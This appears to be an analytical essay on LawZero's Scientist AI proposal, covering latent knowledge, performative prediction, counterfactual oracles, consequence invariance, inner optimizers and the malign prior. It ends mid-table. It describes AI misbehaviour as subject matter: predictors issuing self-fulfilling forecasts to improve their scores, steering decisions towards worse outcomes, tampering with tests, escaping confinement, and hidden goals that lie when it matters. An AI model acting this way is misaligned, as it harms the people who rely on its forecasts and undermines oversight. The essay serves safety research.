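The network could also learn the wrong meaning for factual phrasing, treating "X is true" as "Well-informed people would say X". The two agree most of the time, so the error could be hard to notice. For example, until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but a bacterium causes many of them. A predictor trained on records up to 1980 might repeat the doctors' opinion when asked for the cause, even if it had picked up signs of the bacterium from biopsy data.

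This is a case of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of making a model's answers reflect what it has worked out internally. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set it out in a 2021 report. Existing assistants have this problem too. Wiblin summarizes Bengio's view as being that they may represent the truth internally but answer with what some persona would say.

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect the Scientist AI to do better. First, the same words appear in measurements, claims, contradictions and translations, and a single meaning has to fit them all. A network that gave factual phrasing a different, hidden meaning would need a more complicated model of the world and would fit the data less well. Second, the Explainer's reasoning consists of ordinary sentences, and the Predictor's probabilities for those sentences determine the answer. If a plausible justification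 didn't support the conclusion, the probabilities would be inconsistent, which training penalizes.

The first reason depends on the subject. "What doctors would say" is a simple idea that predicts medical textbooks very well. The system already has a separate phrasing for what doctors say, though, so a hypothesis about the actual cause of ulcers is useful only if it explains something more, such as the biopsies. Plentiful measurements should help the system distinguish what is true from what people say, but when almost all the data is testimony, there is much less to stop factual phrasing from becoming a report of opinion again.

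Bengio and colleagues call their solution partial. The network may represent things that can't be put into words, and it may have made deductions that its answers don't reveal. In his talk, Bengio accepted this limit but said the system might withhold knowledge without ever lying, so people could trust it when it was highly confident.

Bengio and colleagues support a weaker claim in the 2026 paper. They define a failure of caution as the Predictor being much more confident than the ideal reasoner would be. With a threshold of 0.1, for instance, an answer above 95 percent counts as a failure when the ideal answer is below 90 percent. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor approaches the ideal answers on the questions people will ask, which is most of what one would want to establish. They also note that a Predictor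 with finite training may still be overconfident on unusual questions.

### Claims about values

Some sentences may have no truth value for the system to estimate. Philosophers disagree about whether "Torture is wrong" is true in the way that "Water boils at 100 °C" is, or whether it expresses an attitude. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization doesn't take a side in this dispute, because everyone can accept the record "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'", whatever they think about ethics. They add that even if moral truths exist, the system isn't guaranteed to find them.

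This settles how to store the sentence but not what to do with it. Under the compulsory rule, a communication act asserting X needs the hypothesis "X is true". To apply the rule, the pipeline has to determine whether "Torture is wrong" asserts something about the world or only expresses an attitude, which is the question the reply was meant to avoid.

Many practical questions also mix facts and values. A product that seriously injures one user in a million may be safe by one person's standard and unsafe by another's. The Predictor can estimate the injury rate and how many people would call that rate acceptable, but someone still has to choose the standard before "Is it safe?" has a factual answer.

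### What remains to be built and tested

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no finished algorithm. A program that meets them would have to handle sarcasm, fiction, anonymous posts and quotations inside quotations. A language model is the obvious candidate, but it would make mistakes. The most harmful mistake would be to record hearsay as a factual observation, because the Predictor treats every record as certain. If the program made this mistake once in every 10,000 records, a dataset of ten billion records would contain a million unverified claims labeled as observed facts. This is a good reason to make communication acts the default. Bengio and colleagues also recommend checking data quality, and giving more cautious answers where such errors are likely.

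They also specify that the Predictor should not start from a pre-trained language model, because it has to learn factual phrasing from a large amount of contextualized data. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed". A developer could therefore reuse existing text and many existing techniques, but the proposal is more expensive than it first appears because the developer could not reuse trained networks, where most of the money has gone. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier-scale model would need billions.

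Wiblin also mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice, or who think it may arrive too late to matter. He himself doubted Bengio's suggestion that such a system might be more capable than current ones, because companies would then have a reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that companies didn't really understand the idea, partly because he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small changes to what they already do. His explanation may well be right, but it isn't evidence that the method works.

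When LawZero (2026) announced the mathematical paper in July, it described the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and said the team was proposing experiments to test them. One cheaper option is to fine-tune a pre-trained language model on contextualized data with LawZero's training objective. Bengio and colleagues think this could provide evidence about safety and accuracy, even though the resulting system wouldn't meet their specification. Such a model would already have learned to write like the people in its training text, so a poor result might be due to that earlier training.

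A small experiment that trains models from scratch, like the one by Tice and colleagues, would avoid that difficulty. Researchers could add the same large set of false claims to three datasets, then train one model on raw text, a second on contextualized text with the ordinary next-word loss, and a third on contextualized text with LawZero's objective. Comparing the first two models would show the effect of the records alone, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of changing the objective.

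## Scoring predictions without rewarding influence

Converting the training text into records of who said what doesn't determine how to score the predictor that learns from them. Scoring it by whether its forecasts come true works badly when people read the forecasts and act on them, because the predictor can then improve its score by changing what happens. The method works for events that forecasts can't affect, such as eclipses.

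The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the probability it really believes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write the condition as S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q), where S(p, q) is the expected score of forecast p when the true probabilities are q. The logarithmic loss from pre-training is a proper scoring rule with its sign reversed. Squared error is another, and it shows the problem more clearly. If a forecaster reports probability p for an event whose true probability is q, the expected squared error is

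q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

On the right-hand side, (p − q)² measures how far the report is from the true probability, and q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is. A forecaster with no influence can only reduce (p − q)², which it does by reporting q. A forecaster whose report affects q can also reduce q(1 − q), by making the event almost certain or almost impossible.

### The bank run

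Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance of a bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If it publishes 40 percent, some readers get nervous and the chance of a run really is 40 percent. If it publishes 95 percent, most readers panic and the chance is 95 percent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the first and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. When the AI is scored on real outcomes, its expected error is therefore about five times smaller if it gives the forecast that causes the panic.

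The score favours certainty, whether the bank fails or survives. A forecast of 5 percent would score exactly as well as one of 95 percent if it were also self-fulfilling. But the AI may find it easier to make some outcomes certain than others. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the worst case: "a dead human is more predictable than a live one".

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the likelihood of the outcome it predicts. This effect can also make a forecast wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a driving route that stops being the fastest because so many drivers were told it was.

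Oesterheld and colleagues have their own version of the bank example, in which the chance of a run after the newspaper publishes p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if f(p) = p. Here the only self-consistent forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 percent, and the table compares them with a forecast of 100 percent.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
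|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is 100 percent, which causes the run and also overstates its probability. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring it as close to self-consistent as one likes, provided the forecaster's influence has a limit. They prove that no scoring rule can do this when there are three or more possible outcomes.

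One might object that ordinary training never calculates how a forecast affects the world, so it can't teach a predictor to exploit the effect. Hudson lists several ways it could happen anyway. The model might search for the answer with the best expected score, or carry habits from historical data into a setting where its answers have influence. Developers or customers might also keep the models that forecast best and drop the others. (Whether such a search could form without anyone rewarding it is a separate question.)

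People can adapt to a predictor in ways that raise its accuracy. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 participants faced the same choice in five rounds and saw an AI's prediction of their choice after each round. The AI's prediction policy never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent because the participants adapted to it. A developer who looked only at the accuracy figures might have thought the AI was learning.

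### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Contributors to online forums had suggested using a random device to occasionally hide a predictor's answer, and having the predictor forecast what happens when its answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned this idea into a design called the counterfactual oracle. They made the worst-case assumption that the oracle was an extremely intelligent agent that would escape confinement if doing so raised its reward.

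The oracle writes its answer, and the device then either erases it or leaves it in place. If the device erases the answer, no person ever sees it, and an automatic system waits for the event and scores the hidden answer against it. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read what it wrote. The oracle therefore gains no reward by tricking its readers, because its reward is always zero when people read the answer.

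Suppose the bank has a 20 percent chance of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing. On the erased occasions, a forecast of 20 percent has an expected squared error of 0.16, while a forecast of 95 percent has one of 0.75² + 0.16 ≈ 0.72. The scoring therefore doesn't reward the oracle for starting a panic.

At a 1 percent erasure rate, the device erases about 100 of every 10,000 answers, and only those provide feedback. A builder who needs 1,000 scored answers must therefore ask about 100,000 questions, or 2,000 sessions' worth if the oracle answers 50 at a time. People also never see one answer in a hundred, even in an emergency. The system must very reliably avoid scoring the answers that people read. If a fault caused it to score 1 percent of those 9,900 answers, that would add 99 scores to the 100 legitimate ones, and about half the feedback would reward influence again.

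Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read a forecast, it didn't affect the company's profit. If investors read it, the profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts went unread, but its error on profits that followed a published forecast never went to zero. For a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast, the network forecasts 6, and the company then earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if investors read it. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have matched the profit that followed it.

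The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which usually differs slightly from what its readers want to know. This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts they can prove wrong. A forecast that a fire will kill 100 people if nobody acts is useful because somebody will act. But such predictions may be uninformative for an organisation that relies on the oracle every day. If a hospital always waits another day when an answer goes missing, the oracle will correctly predict that the hospital waits.

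The automatic system can also score only questions whose answers it can check, so if the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment without having seen the forecast. After an erasure, people must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer. The oracle must also be unable to tell which answers the device will erase, or its score would not constrain the answers people read. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning. This avoids losing answers, but the forecasts are then only as good as that model.

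### Restricting answers to a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say. The builder lists answers that seem safe, perhaps just "yes" and "no", and the oracle picks one. It gets its whole reward for that answer before the next question, so it can't gain from a series of answers that are dangerous only in combination.

For the same reason, a builder can't get around the limit by using several oracles at once. Suppose a 5-bit message, which can distinguish 32 answers, is short enough to be safe. Two oracles that each supply 5 bits can together pick out any of 1,024 answers, and the builder has only checked the 32.

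Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers makes it much harder for it to talk a reader into something, but does little about self-fulfilling forecasts. In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 95 percent if the oracle publishes "yes" and 40 percent if it publishes "no". "Yes" will be right 95 percent of the time and "no" only 60 percent of the time, so an oracle that maximises accuracy will publish "yes" and make a run more likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this problem and recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. Somebody has to know in advance whether a question meets this condition, which is easy for the date of an eclipse and hard for share prices.

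### Making predictors compete

A decision-maker can avoid some of this trouble by asking what would happen under each available action. The forecast for an action then doesn't depend on which action the decision-maker takes. But the predictor can still misreport what would happen under one action so that the decision-maker picks another.

Suppose drug A cures 50 percent of patients and drug B cures 25 percent. A clinic asks a predictor about both drugs, gives patients the one with the higher forecast cure rate, and scores that forecast with the logarithmic rule. If the predictor is honest, the clinic picks A, and the expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the predictor says that A cures only 20 percent and forecasts B honestly, the clinic picks B, and the expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56. The predictor scores higher by steering patients to the worse drug because B's outcomes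 are easier to predict than A's. Hudson, who uses these same probabilities, cites a 2010 proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that no single-predictor scoring rule can prevent this while treating all outcomes alike.

His solution uses at least two predictors. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. The clinic judges each drug by its most favourable forecast. If one predictor forecasts 20 percent for drug A and the other gives its honest estimate of 50 percent, the clinic still picks A, and the first predictor scores −0.92 − (−0.69) = −0.22. If both forecast 20 percent, either can gain 0.22 by switching to 50 percent. A predictor no longer benefits from steering the clinic towards the more predictable drug, because that makes the task easier for both predictors and leaves the difference in their accuracy unchanged.

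Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the forecasts for the chosen action are honest and the best action is chosen. In a toy environment, models trained this way didn't become manipulative, and the training removed manipulation that models had already learned.

The proof assumes that every predictor has the true probabilities. Real predictors have different information, which restores the incentive to influence the decision. If one predictor can forecast the results of surgery more accurately than its rival, it can expect to outscore that rival whenever the clinic chooses surgery, so it has an incentive to make surgery look good. The clinic also has to follow its decision rule when the forecasts disagree, which Hudson admits may be hard. And the method works only if the forecasts affect the outcome solely through the clinic's decision. If depositors read forecasts about a bank directly,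 a predictor whose forecast sets off a panic can still outscore a rival with a less alarming forecast.

### Consequence invariance

These remedies all score a predictor on events that happen after it answers, then try to ensure that it gains nothing by influencing them. LawZero would instead prevent such events from affecting the training. Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in the objective, the updates to the network or the choice between its saved versions (checkpoints) favour a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. The ban covers effects that the developers observe, predict or merely want.

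The developers therefore fix the dataset before training starts. The objective penalizes the Predictor for departing from the probabilities the dataset supports, and the developers choose among checkpoints using measurements on the same data. If the newspaper publishes a forecast and a run follows, no information about the run reaches the training program.

A good predictor should still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, so the training includes questions about them. Fornasiere and colleagues describe these as questions about how likely an event would be if the answer were q, regardless of what the Predictor would really answer. In the bank example, the training program asks for the chance of a run if the published answer is 40 percent, and then if it is 95 percent. The right replies are 40 and 95 percent. Because the question specifies the published number, the Predictor's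 reply can't change how uncertain the event is. The q(1 − q) term in the squared-error formula is therefore constant again, and the Predictor can reduce the penalty only by replying accurately. It can learn the whole curve f without gaining from one point on it rather than another.

The source of the right replies is much less clear. A dataset fixed before deployment contains no examples of how depositors respond to this Predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. They assume that the causes that operated in the past will also operate in the future. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of these questions an open problem. A Predictor that misjudged the curve would have no motive to cause a run, but the newspaper could still cause one by publishing the Predictor's answer.

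Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. If possible futures that were equally likely before training have their labels swapped throughout, training must treat the relabelled Predictor exactly as it treated the original, because training must not favour one of those futures over another. Their example is a number that goes up or down by one at each step. Any published forecast between 25 and 75 percent for an upward step is self-fulfilling, because it becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore push the number towards +10 by forecasting 75 percent whenever the number is lower and 25 percent whenever it is higher.

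Up and down are interchangeable in this example, so a predictor that respects the symmetry must give an upward step from +5 the same probability as a downward step from −5. Pushing towards +10 gives these steps probabilities of 75 and 25 percent, so the symmetry rules it out. The symmetry allows pushing towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. They impose it on the training process rather than on every half-trained Predictor, because a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly make some asymmetric errors.

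### Choosing between self-consistent forecasts

Once the Predictor has learned that forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each come true, the system still has to choose which one to give the newspaper. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, and require its criteria to be explicit and audited. One criterion they accept is the lowest predicted chance of harm, which here selects 10 percent. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a criterion that ignores consequences, picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If that means the most uncertain forecast, it selects 60 percent, which makes a bank run six times as likely as the 10 percent forecast would.

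So a rule that ignores consequences may cause harm, and making it avoid harm means building in a preference about how the world should go. The design still requires this choice, but moves it from a network that nobody can fully inspect to a few lines of code that people can read and argue about, which seems a real improvement.

Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. In an example from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. Any forecast up to 70 percent therefore leads to 90 percent mortality, and any higher forecast leads to 20 percent. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold may release the forecast that comes closest to being self-consistent. Here that forecast is exactly 70 percent,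 which is 20 points too low and leaves the patient without extra care.

LawZero's guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the chance of harm too much, might not catch this. It compares releasing the answer with withholding it, and if the unit gives no extra care without a forecast, releasing the answer leaves the patient no worse off. Bengio and colleagues say that their framework assumes withholding is the cautious option and that other cases need separate analysis. A simpler solution here is to tell the doctors both numbers, 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. If the doctors' decision can't improve the Predictor's score, the Predictor has no incentive to misstate either number.

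### What counts as a breach

A developer could follow the requirement during a single training run and still let the consequences of the model's answers affect it later, most likely by retraining it on data those answers influenced. Suppose the newspaper's forecaster sets each month's forecast to the frequency of runs at banks like this one after its previous forecast. On Oesterheld and colleagues' curve, a first forecast of 70 percent leads to runs 71.8 percent of the time, and later forecasts climb towards 90 percent. If the first forecast were 50 percent, later ones would fall towards 10 percent. Nobody rewards influence in either case, but the first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

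Retraining of this kind settles on a self-consistent forecast, whereas selection for the best score can push the forecast to 100 percent. Retraining is still far from neutral, and it makes the data misleading. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the paper's worst case, an app's existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the predictions would look excellent if checked only on existing users. The paper also finds that retraining on data distorted in this way can improve the guarantees on how well a model generalizes, so developers needn't discard such data.

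LawZero permits later observations in the dataset for a new training run. Whether that is safe depends on what the records contain. If they show only that a bank suffered a run in May, the next Predictor will probably infer that the bank was weak. If they also show that a newspaper published a 70 percent forecast two days earlier, it can learn that forecasts cause runs. A developer would have to record every influential answer along with what followed, which is feasible for a newspaper column but much harder for a chatbot with millions of users.

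Using user ratings as rewards breaks the rule against rewarding influence. Bengio and colleagues single out reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. The same ratings could be harmless in the dataset as records that a certain user gave a certain answer five stars. The Predictor would then learn to forecast what pleases people, but training would not favour versions of it that please them.

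Choosing which model to release is easier to overlook. Suppose a company tries out two forecasters in similar towns for a year and releases the one with the lower error. One publishes 40 percent and the other 95 percent, and both forecasts are self-fulfilling. The company will probably release the second, because its expected error is 0.0475 and the first's is 0.24, even though neither network changed during the year. The requirement forbids this, so to comply the company has to compare the two on records from before the trial.

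Taken strictly, the requirement also forbids selecting against harm. A company that discovers its forecaster caused a bank run should switch it off. But if it then keeps training replacements until no run makes the news, it selects for forecasters whose harm goes unnoticed as well as for harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on the guardrail to prevent harm. Competition between companies can also select for influence, and no developer can fully control it. If customers keep buying from the company with the best record, competition favors forecasters that make the world more predictable, however carefully each company trains its own. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways that forecasters can be rewarded for influence.

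### Pre-training and post-training compared

Ordinary pre-training does well at scoring predictions without rewarding influence, because a model's predictions can't change its training text and developers can choose between checkpoints by their loss on held-out text. It would fail at this if developers chose the training text based on how customers had reacted to an earlier model. Text that earlier models wrote or influenced also brings some consequences of deployment into training, usually without any record of where they came from.

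A model can pass this test and still write the blackmailer's letter, because the blackmailer's aims come from the training text. Consequence invariance only prevents training from favouring a predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero therefore also needs contextualization, and neither measure can replace the other.

Instruction tuning is a borderline case. It uses fixed example dialogues and the same loss as pre-training. Training on dialogues that people wrote simply to show what an answer looks like does not reward influence. But if the company kept only dialogues that had pleased earlier users, the model learns from that selection, even though it happened before training began.

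Reinforcement learning on human approval rewards influence, because the reward is an effect of the answer. If the reward depended on events in the world, it could even favour an answer like the one that talked Yudkowsky's patient into suicide.

Whether an automatic check rewards influence depends on the check. If answers to mathematics problems are scored against a fixed key, the model can't change which answer is right, so the reward is much closer to a prediction loss than to a user's rating. If the model can run code, it may be able to tamper with the tests that score its work, and the reward then depends on what the model does to the computer. Rewarding an agent for completing long tasks, such as repairing a server or winning a customer back, directly rewards its effects on the world.

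## Whether goals could still form inside the predictor

A predictor trained only to match a fixed set of records, without any reward for influence, could still end up with a goal. The training objective judges the network's answers but leaves open how it produces them. A network that pursued its own aim would therefore do as well as any other, provided its answers were good enough during training.

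A goal inside the predictor could come from a search that the network has learned to run. It could also come from the data, if the best explanation of the records involves an agent that shapes the predictions.

### A search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it contains. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A trained network that ran its own search would be an inner optimizer, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer".

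The danger is that the search may have a different objective from the one the developers trained for. In one of the paper's examples, a system learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red, so "go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system with the second objective will skilfully navigate to a red object instead of the door.

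Something similar could happen to a predictor. The objectives "give the probability that the records support" and "make the answer agree with the outcome" give the same loss on a fixed dataset, because no answer can change an existing record. After deployment, a system with the second objective would choose the forecast that causes the bank run. Consequence invariance ensures that training never rewards this objective, but training on old records doesn't penalize it either.

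A dangerous inner optimizer can form only if search helps with the training task and training can produce a network that searches. Its objective must also concern something beyond the current answer. A network that searched through possible next words for the most probable one would be an inner optimizer but would not be dangerous.

Hubinger and colleagues use a rough model to show when search helps. Training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies, and there are N situations that each need their own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest over all N situations. Each situation then gets

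(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, each bit of internal search takes 50 bits to build, and the network can do at most 20 bits of search. With 10 situations, a network without search gets 100 bits per situation, and one with full search gets 20. With 1,000 situations, the network without search gets 1 bit per situation, and the one with full search still gets 20.

Predicting everything people write about is an extremely varied task, which on this model favours search. A bias towards compact solutions also favours search, because a general path-finding routine takes less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. Hubinger and colleagues add that a system able to reason about people, who often plan, can probably reuse the same machinery to plan for itself. Training data that describes agents could therefore make an inner optimizer more likely.

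Other features of training make search less likely. Training usually improves a network in small steps, and half a search algorithm may be useless, so training may have no gradual way to build a complete one. Limits on computation per answer also favour ready-made rules over search. LawZero's Predictor keeps no memory between questions, although the Explainer's chains of statements may restore some of the Predictor's capacity for long calculations.

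Hubinger and colleagues offered these as theoretical considerations and wrote in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous inner optimizers. They also noted that nobody had a general, precise definition of an optimizer, which makes it hard to check whether a network is one.

### Preparing for later words

Experiments have tested the more modest question of whether next-word training makes a network compute anything in order to predict later words. It could, because predicting the tenth word uses results the network computed at the first nine, so training that lowers the loss on the tenth word also adjusts those earlier computations.

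In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) consider two explanations for why a network's internal state can contain information about later words. One is pre-caching, in which the network computes something now that is useful only later. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which the computations that help with the present word also happen to help with later ones. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" networks, in which the loss on a later word could not adjust the computations at earlier ones. If ordinary networks performed much better than myopic ones, that would be evidence of pre-caching.

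They first built a task that required preparation. The network received a series of random numbers and usually only had to repeat the latest one. Occasionally it had to take a multiple of each of the previous ten numbers and add up the sines of those multiples. This is hard to do all at once but easy if the network computed each sine when the number arrived. When the sum came up 30 percent of the time, the ordinary network's loss was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03. Always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26. Even when the sum came up only 1 percent of the time, so that any given sine had about a 90 percent chance of never being needed, the losses were 0.096 and 1.10 respectively.

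Wu and colleagues found that the small model GPT-2 did little pre-caching on real text, but that the larger Pythia 2.8B did a non-negligible amount. Neither model had any post-training, so training on prediction alone can produce some computation for later words.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a result from Gemma 2 that favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The researchers trained a simple linear predictor on the network's internal state to guess words up to five positions further ahead. Features that seemed to exist for later words contributed less to these guesses than features that directly helped predict the next word. Pre-caching can therefore occur without being the main source of a network's apparent foresight. This is compatible with Claude 3.5 Haiku having prepared its rhyme in advance, since an average over ordinary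 text may hide occasional planning.

Even extensive pre-caching wouldn't be evidence of a goal. Since predictions can't change the training text, training rewards the network for preparing for upcoming words, but not for steering towards words that are easier to predict. Reinforcement learning on whole answers does reward such steering, because the model writes the later words itself.

### An agent in the best explanation

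A predictor might have a problem even if its training worked perfectly. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts a 2016 blog post in which Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior, an idealized starting point for prediction, may be "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument at length. The prior covers every computer program that prints a string of symbols and gives a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. To make a prediction, one drops the programs that got the earlier symbols wrong and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

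Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings might work out that someone elsewhere uses the universal prior to make decisions. They could then make their universe output that person's data correctly at first, and change the output when an important decision depends on it.

Suppose the ordinary program behind the data is 500 bits long and the program with the inhabitants is 480. Both fit the past data perfectly, so the second gets 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight of the first, and more past data won't change that. These lengths are invented, but according to the argument, the second program might be shorter because the ordinary one has to specify both the laws of physics and which sensor produces the data. The inhabitants can work out which data people are likely to base decisions on, so their program doesn't have to specify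 the sensor.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation where this could do harm. People ask the predictor what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, and they act on the prediction.

The argument requires that a program short enough to compete contain intelligent beings who want to influence strangers and can identify the right data, and that the user act on the predictions. If computing power is limited, these beings must also predict the data using less computation than the system that contains them. A commenter on *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* accepts this last condition but argues that it is often met, because algorithms for the same problem nearly always differ a lot in efficiency.

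The essay's author was unconvinced by the argument as a whole. Cole Wyeth (2025) describes a different doubt in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. If correct reasoning gives weight to being in somebody's simulation, then people should take that possibility seriously too, and it is odd to call the prediction an attack. Wyeth later changed his mind somewhat.

No real network can run the universal prior. But Christiano points out in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network also uses an implicit prior. He thinks this prior is wrong in ways that are a problem for alignment as well as efficiency.

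In a more ordinary case, the agent is a person in the training records. Suppose the best explanation of a hundred company reports is that a single fraudster wrote them to build trust before telling one big lie. A good predictor should infer this and predict the lie. It can do so safely if it distinguishes "the next report will claim a profit" from "the company made a profit", as contextualization is meant to ensure. The risk is greater if a strategic agent is the best explanation of the records that the system treats as facts.

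Bengio and colleagues reply that the ideal posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign, can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. If the evidence pointed to such an agent, the posterior would also assign a high probability to the harm that agent was planning, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. They add that users could find the agent by asking the system to explain the data.

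This works well for the fraudster but less well for Christiano's inhabitants, because their hypothesis would also supply the answer to the question about harm, and they would choose "no harm". Bengio and colleagues require the same causal mechanisms to operate in the past and the future, but this doesn't obviously exclude the inhabitants, since "tell the truth until a lie is useful" is also an unchanging rule.

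*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* offers a possible remedy, in which a system that imitates people asks for help whenever the programs it considers plausible disagree. The malign program has to match the honest one until it lies. If the honest program then predicts 2 percent and the malign one 60 percent, the system asks a person instead of answering. This works only if an honest program is among those the system still considers plausible. If the honest program starts with a millionth of the malign one's weight, the system has to keep very unlikely programs under consideration, and it will probably ask for help often.

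### The safety bound, step by step

Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous Predictors are possible. Their theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training will produce one.

The developers first specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They then compare how likely H is if the system answers questions and if it always declines. A Predictor is dangerous if answering, with the guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If H has a 1 percent chance when the system always declines, a threshold of 0.7 allows that chance to rise to about 2 percent.

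The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a dangerous Predictor usually has to underestimate harm many times. The argument covers harms that need many coordinated errors, or very large ones, but not misuse by people or harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes.

The next step is to divide all possible Predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same value of the training objective. This value, the loss, measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal posterior. One band might contain every Predictor with a loss between 0.10 and 0.11.

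R is the largest dangerous fraction in any band before training, when the network's parameters are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can raise the dangerous fraction in any band, at any step. At a given step, the chance of having a dangerous Predictor is therefore

Σ P(band) · P(dangerous | band) ≤ Σ P(band) · C · R = C · R

because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. If R is 10⁻⁹ and C is 10³, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is 10⁹, the bound is 1, which gives no assurance.

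The theorem formally requires only that C be finite. This is a very weak requirement, because if the fraction of dangerous Predictors is 10⁻⁹, multiplying it by a C of 10⁹ makes every Predictor in the band dangerous. The bound is useful only if C is much smaller than 1/R.

It can also be much too pessimistic, because it may combine the worst fraction from one band with the worst increase from another. Suppose one band has a dangerous fraction of 10⁻⁹ that training raises tenfold, and another has a fraction of 10⁻¹⁵ that training raises a millionfold. The actual fractions after training are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹, but C · R is 10⁻³. A version in the paper's appendix avoids this by treating each band separately.

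### Why R and C might be small

Bengio and colleagues explain why R should be small using the example of a mental-health chatbot whose replies pass through the guardrail. Severe harm to 100 users might require the Predictor to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the 1 percent is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

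Their appendix makes a similar argument with geometry. A Predictor's errors can be treated as a direction in a space with, for example, 1,000 dimensions, 10 of which matter for H. If all directions are equally likely, those 10 dimensions contain 1 percent of the squared error on average, and the chance that they contain at least 10 percent is below 1 in 10³¹. But if the loss barely penalizes errors in those dimensions, they may contain 10 percent on average, and then a share that large is common. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity can "collapse" if harmful errors line up with such "flat" directions.

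They expect C to be small because training receives no signal about which Predictors are dangerous. Training can still favour dangerous ones by accident if danger correlates with something that affects training, such as gradient size. They expect any such effect to depend on the number of critical errors, which is far smaller than the number of possible questions.

Only part of this case is proved:

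| Claim | Basis in the paper |
|---|---|
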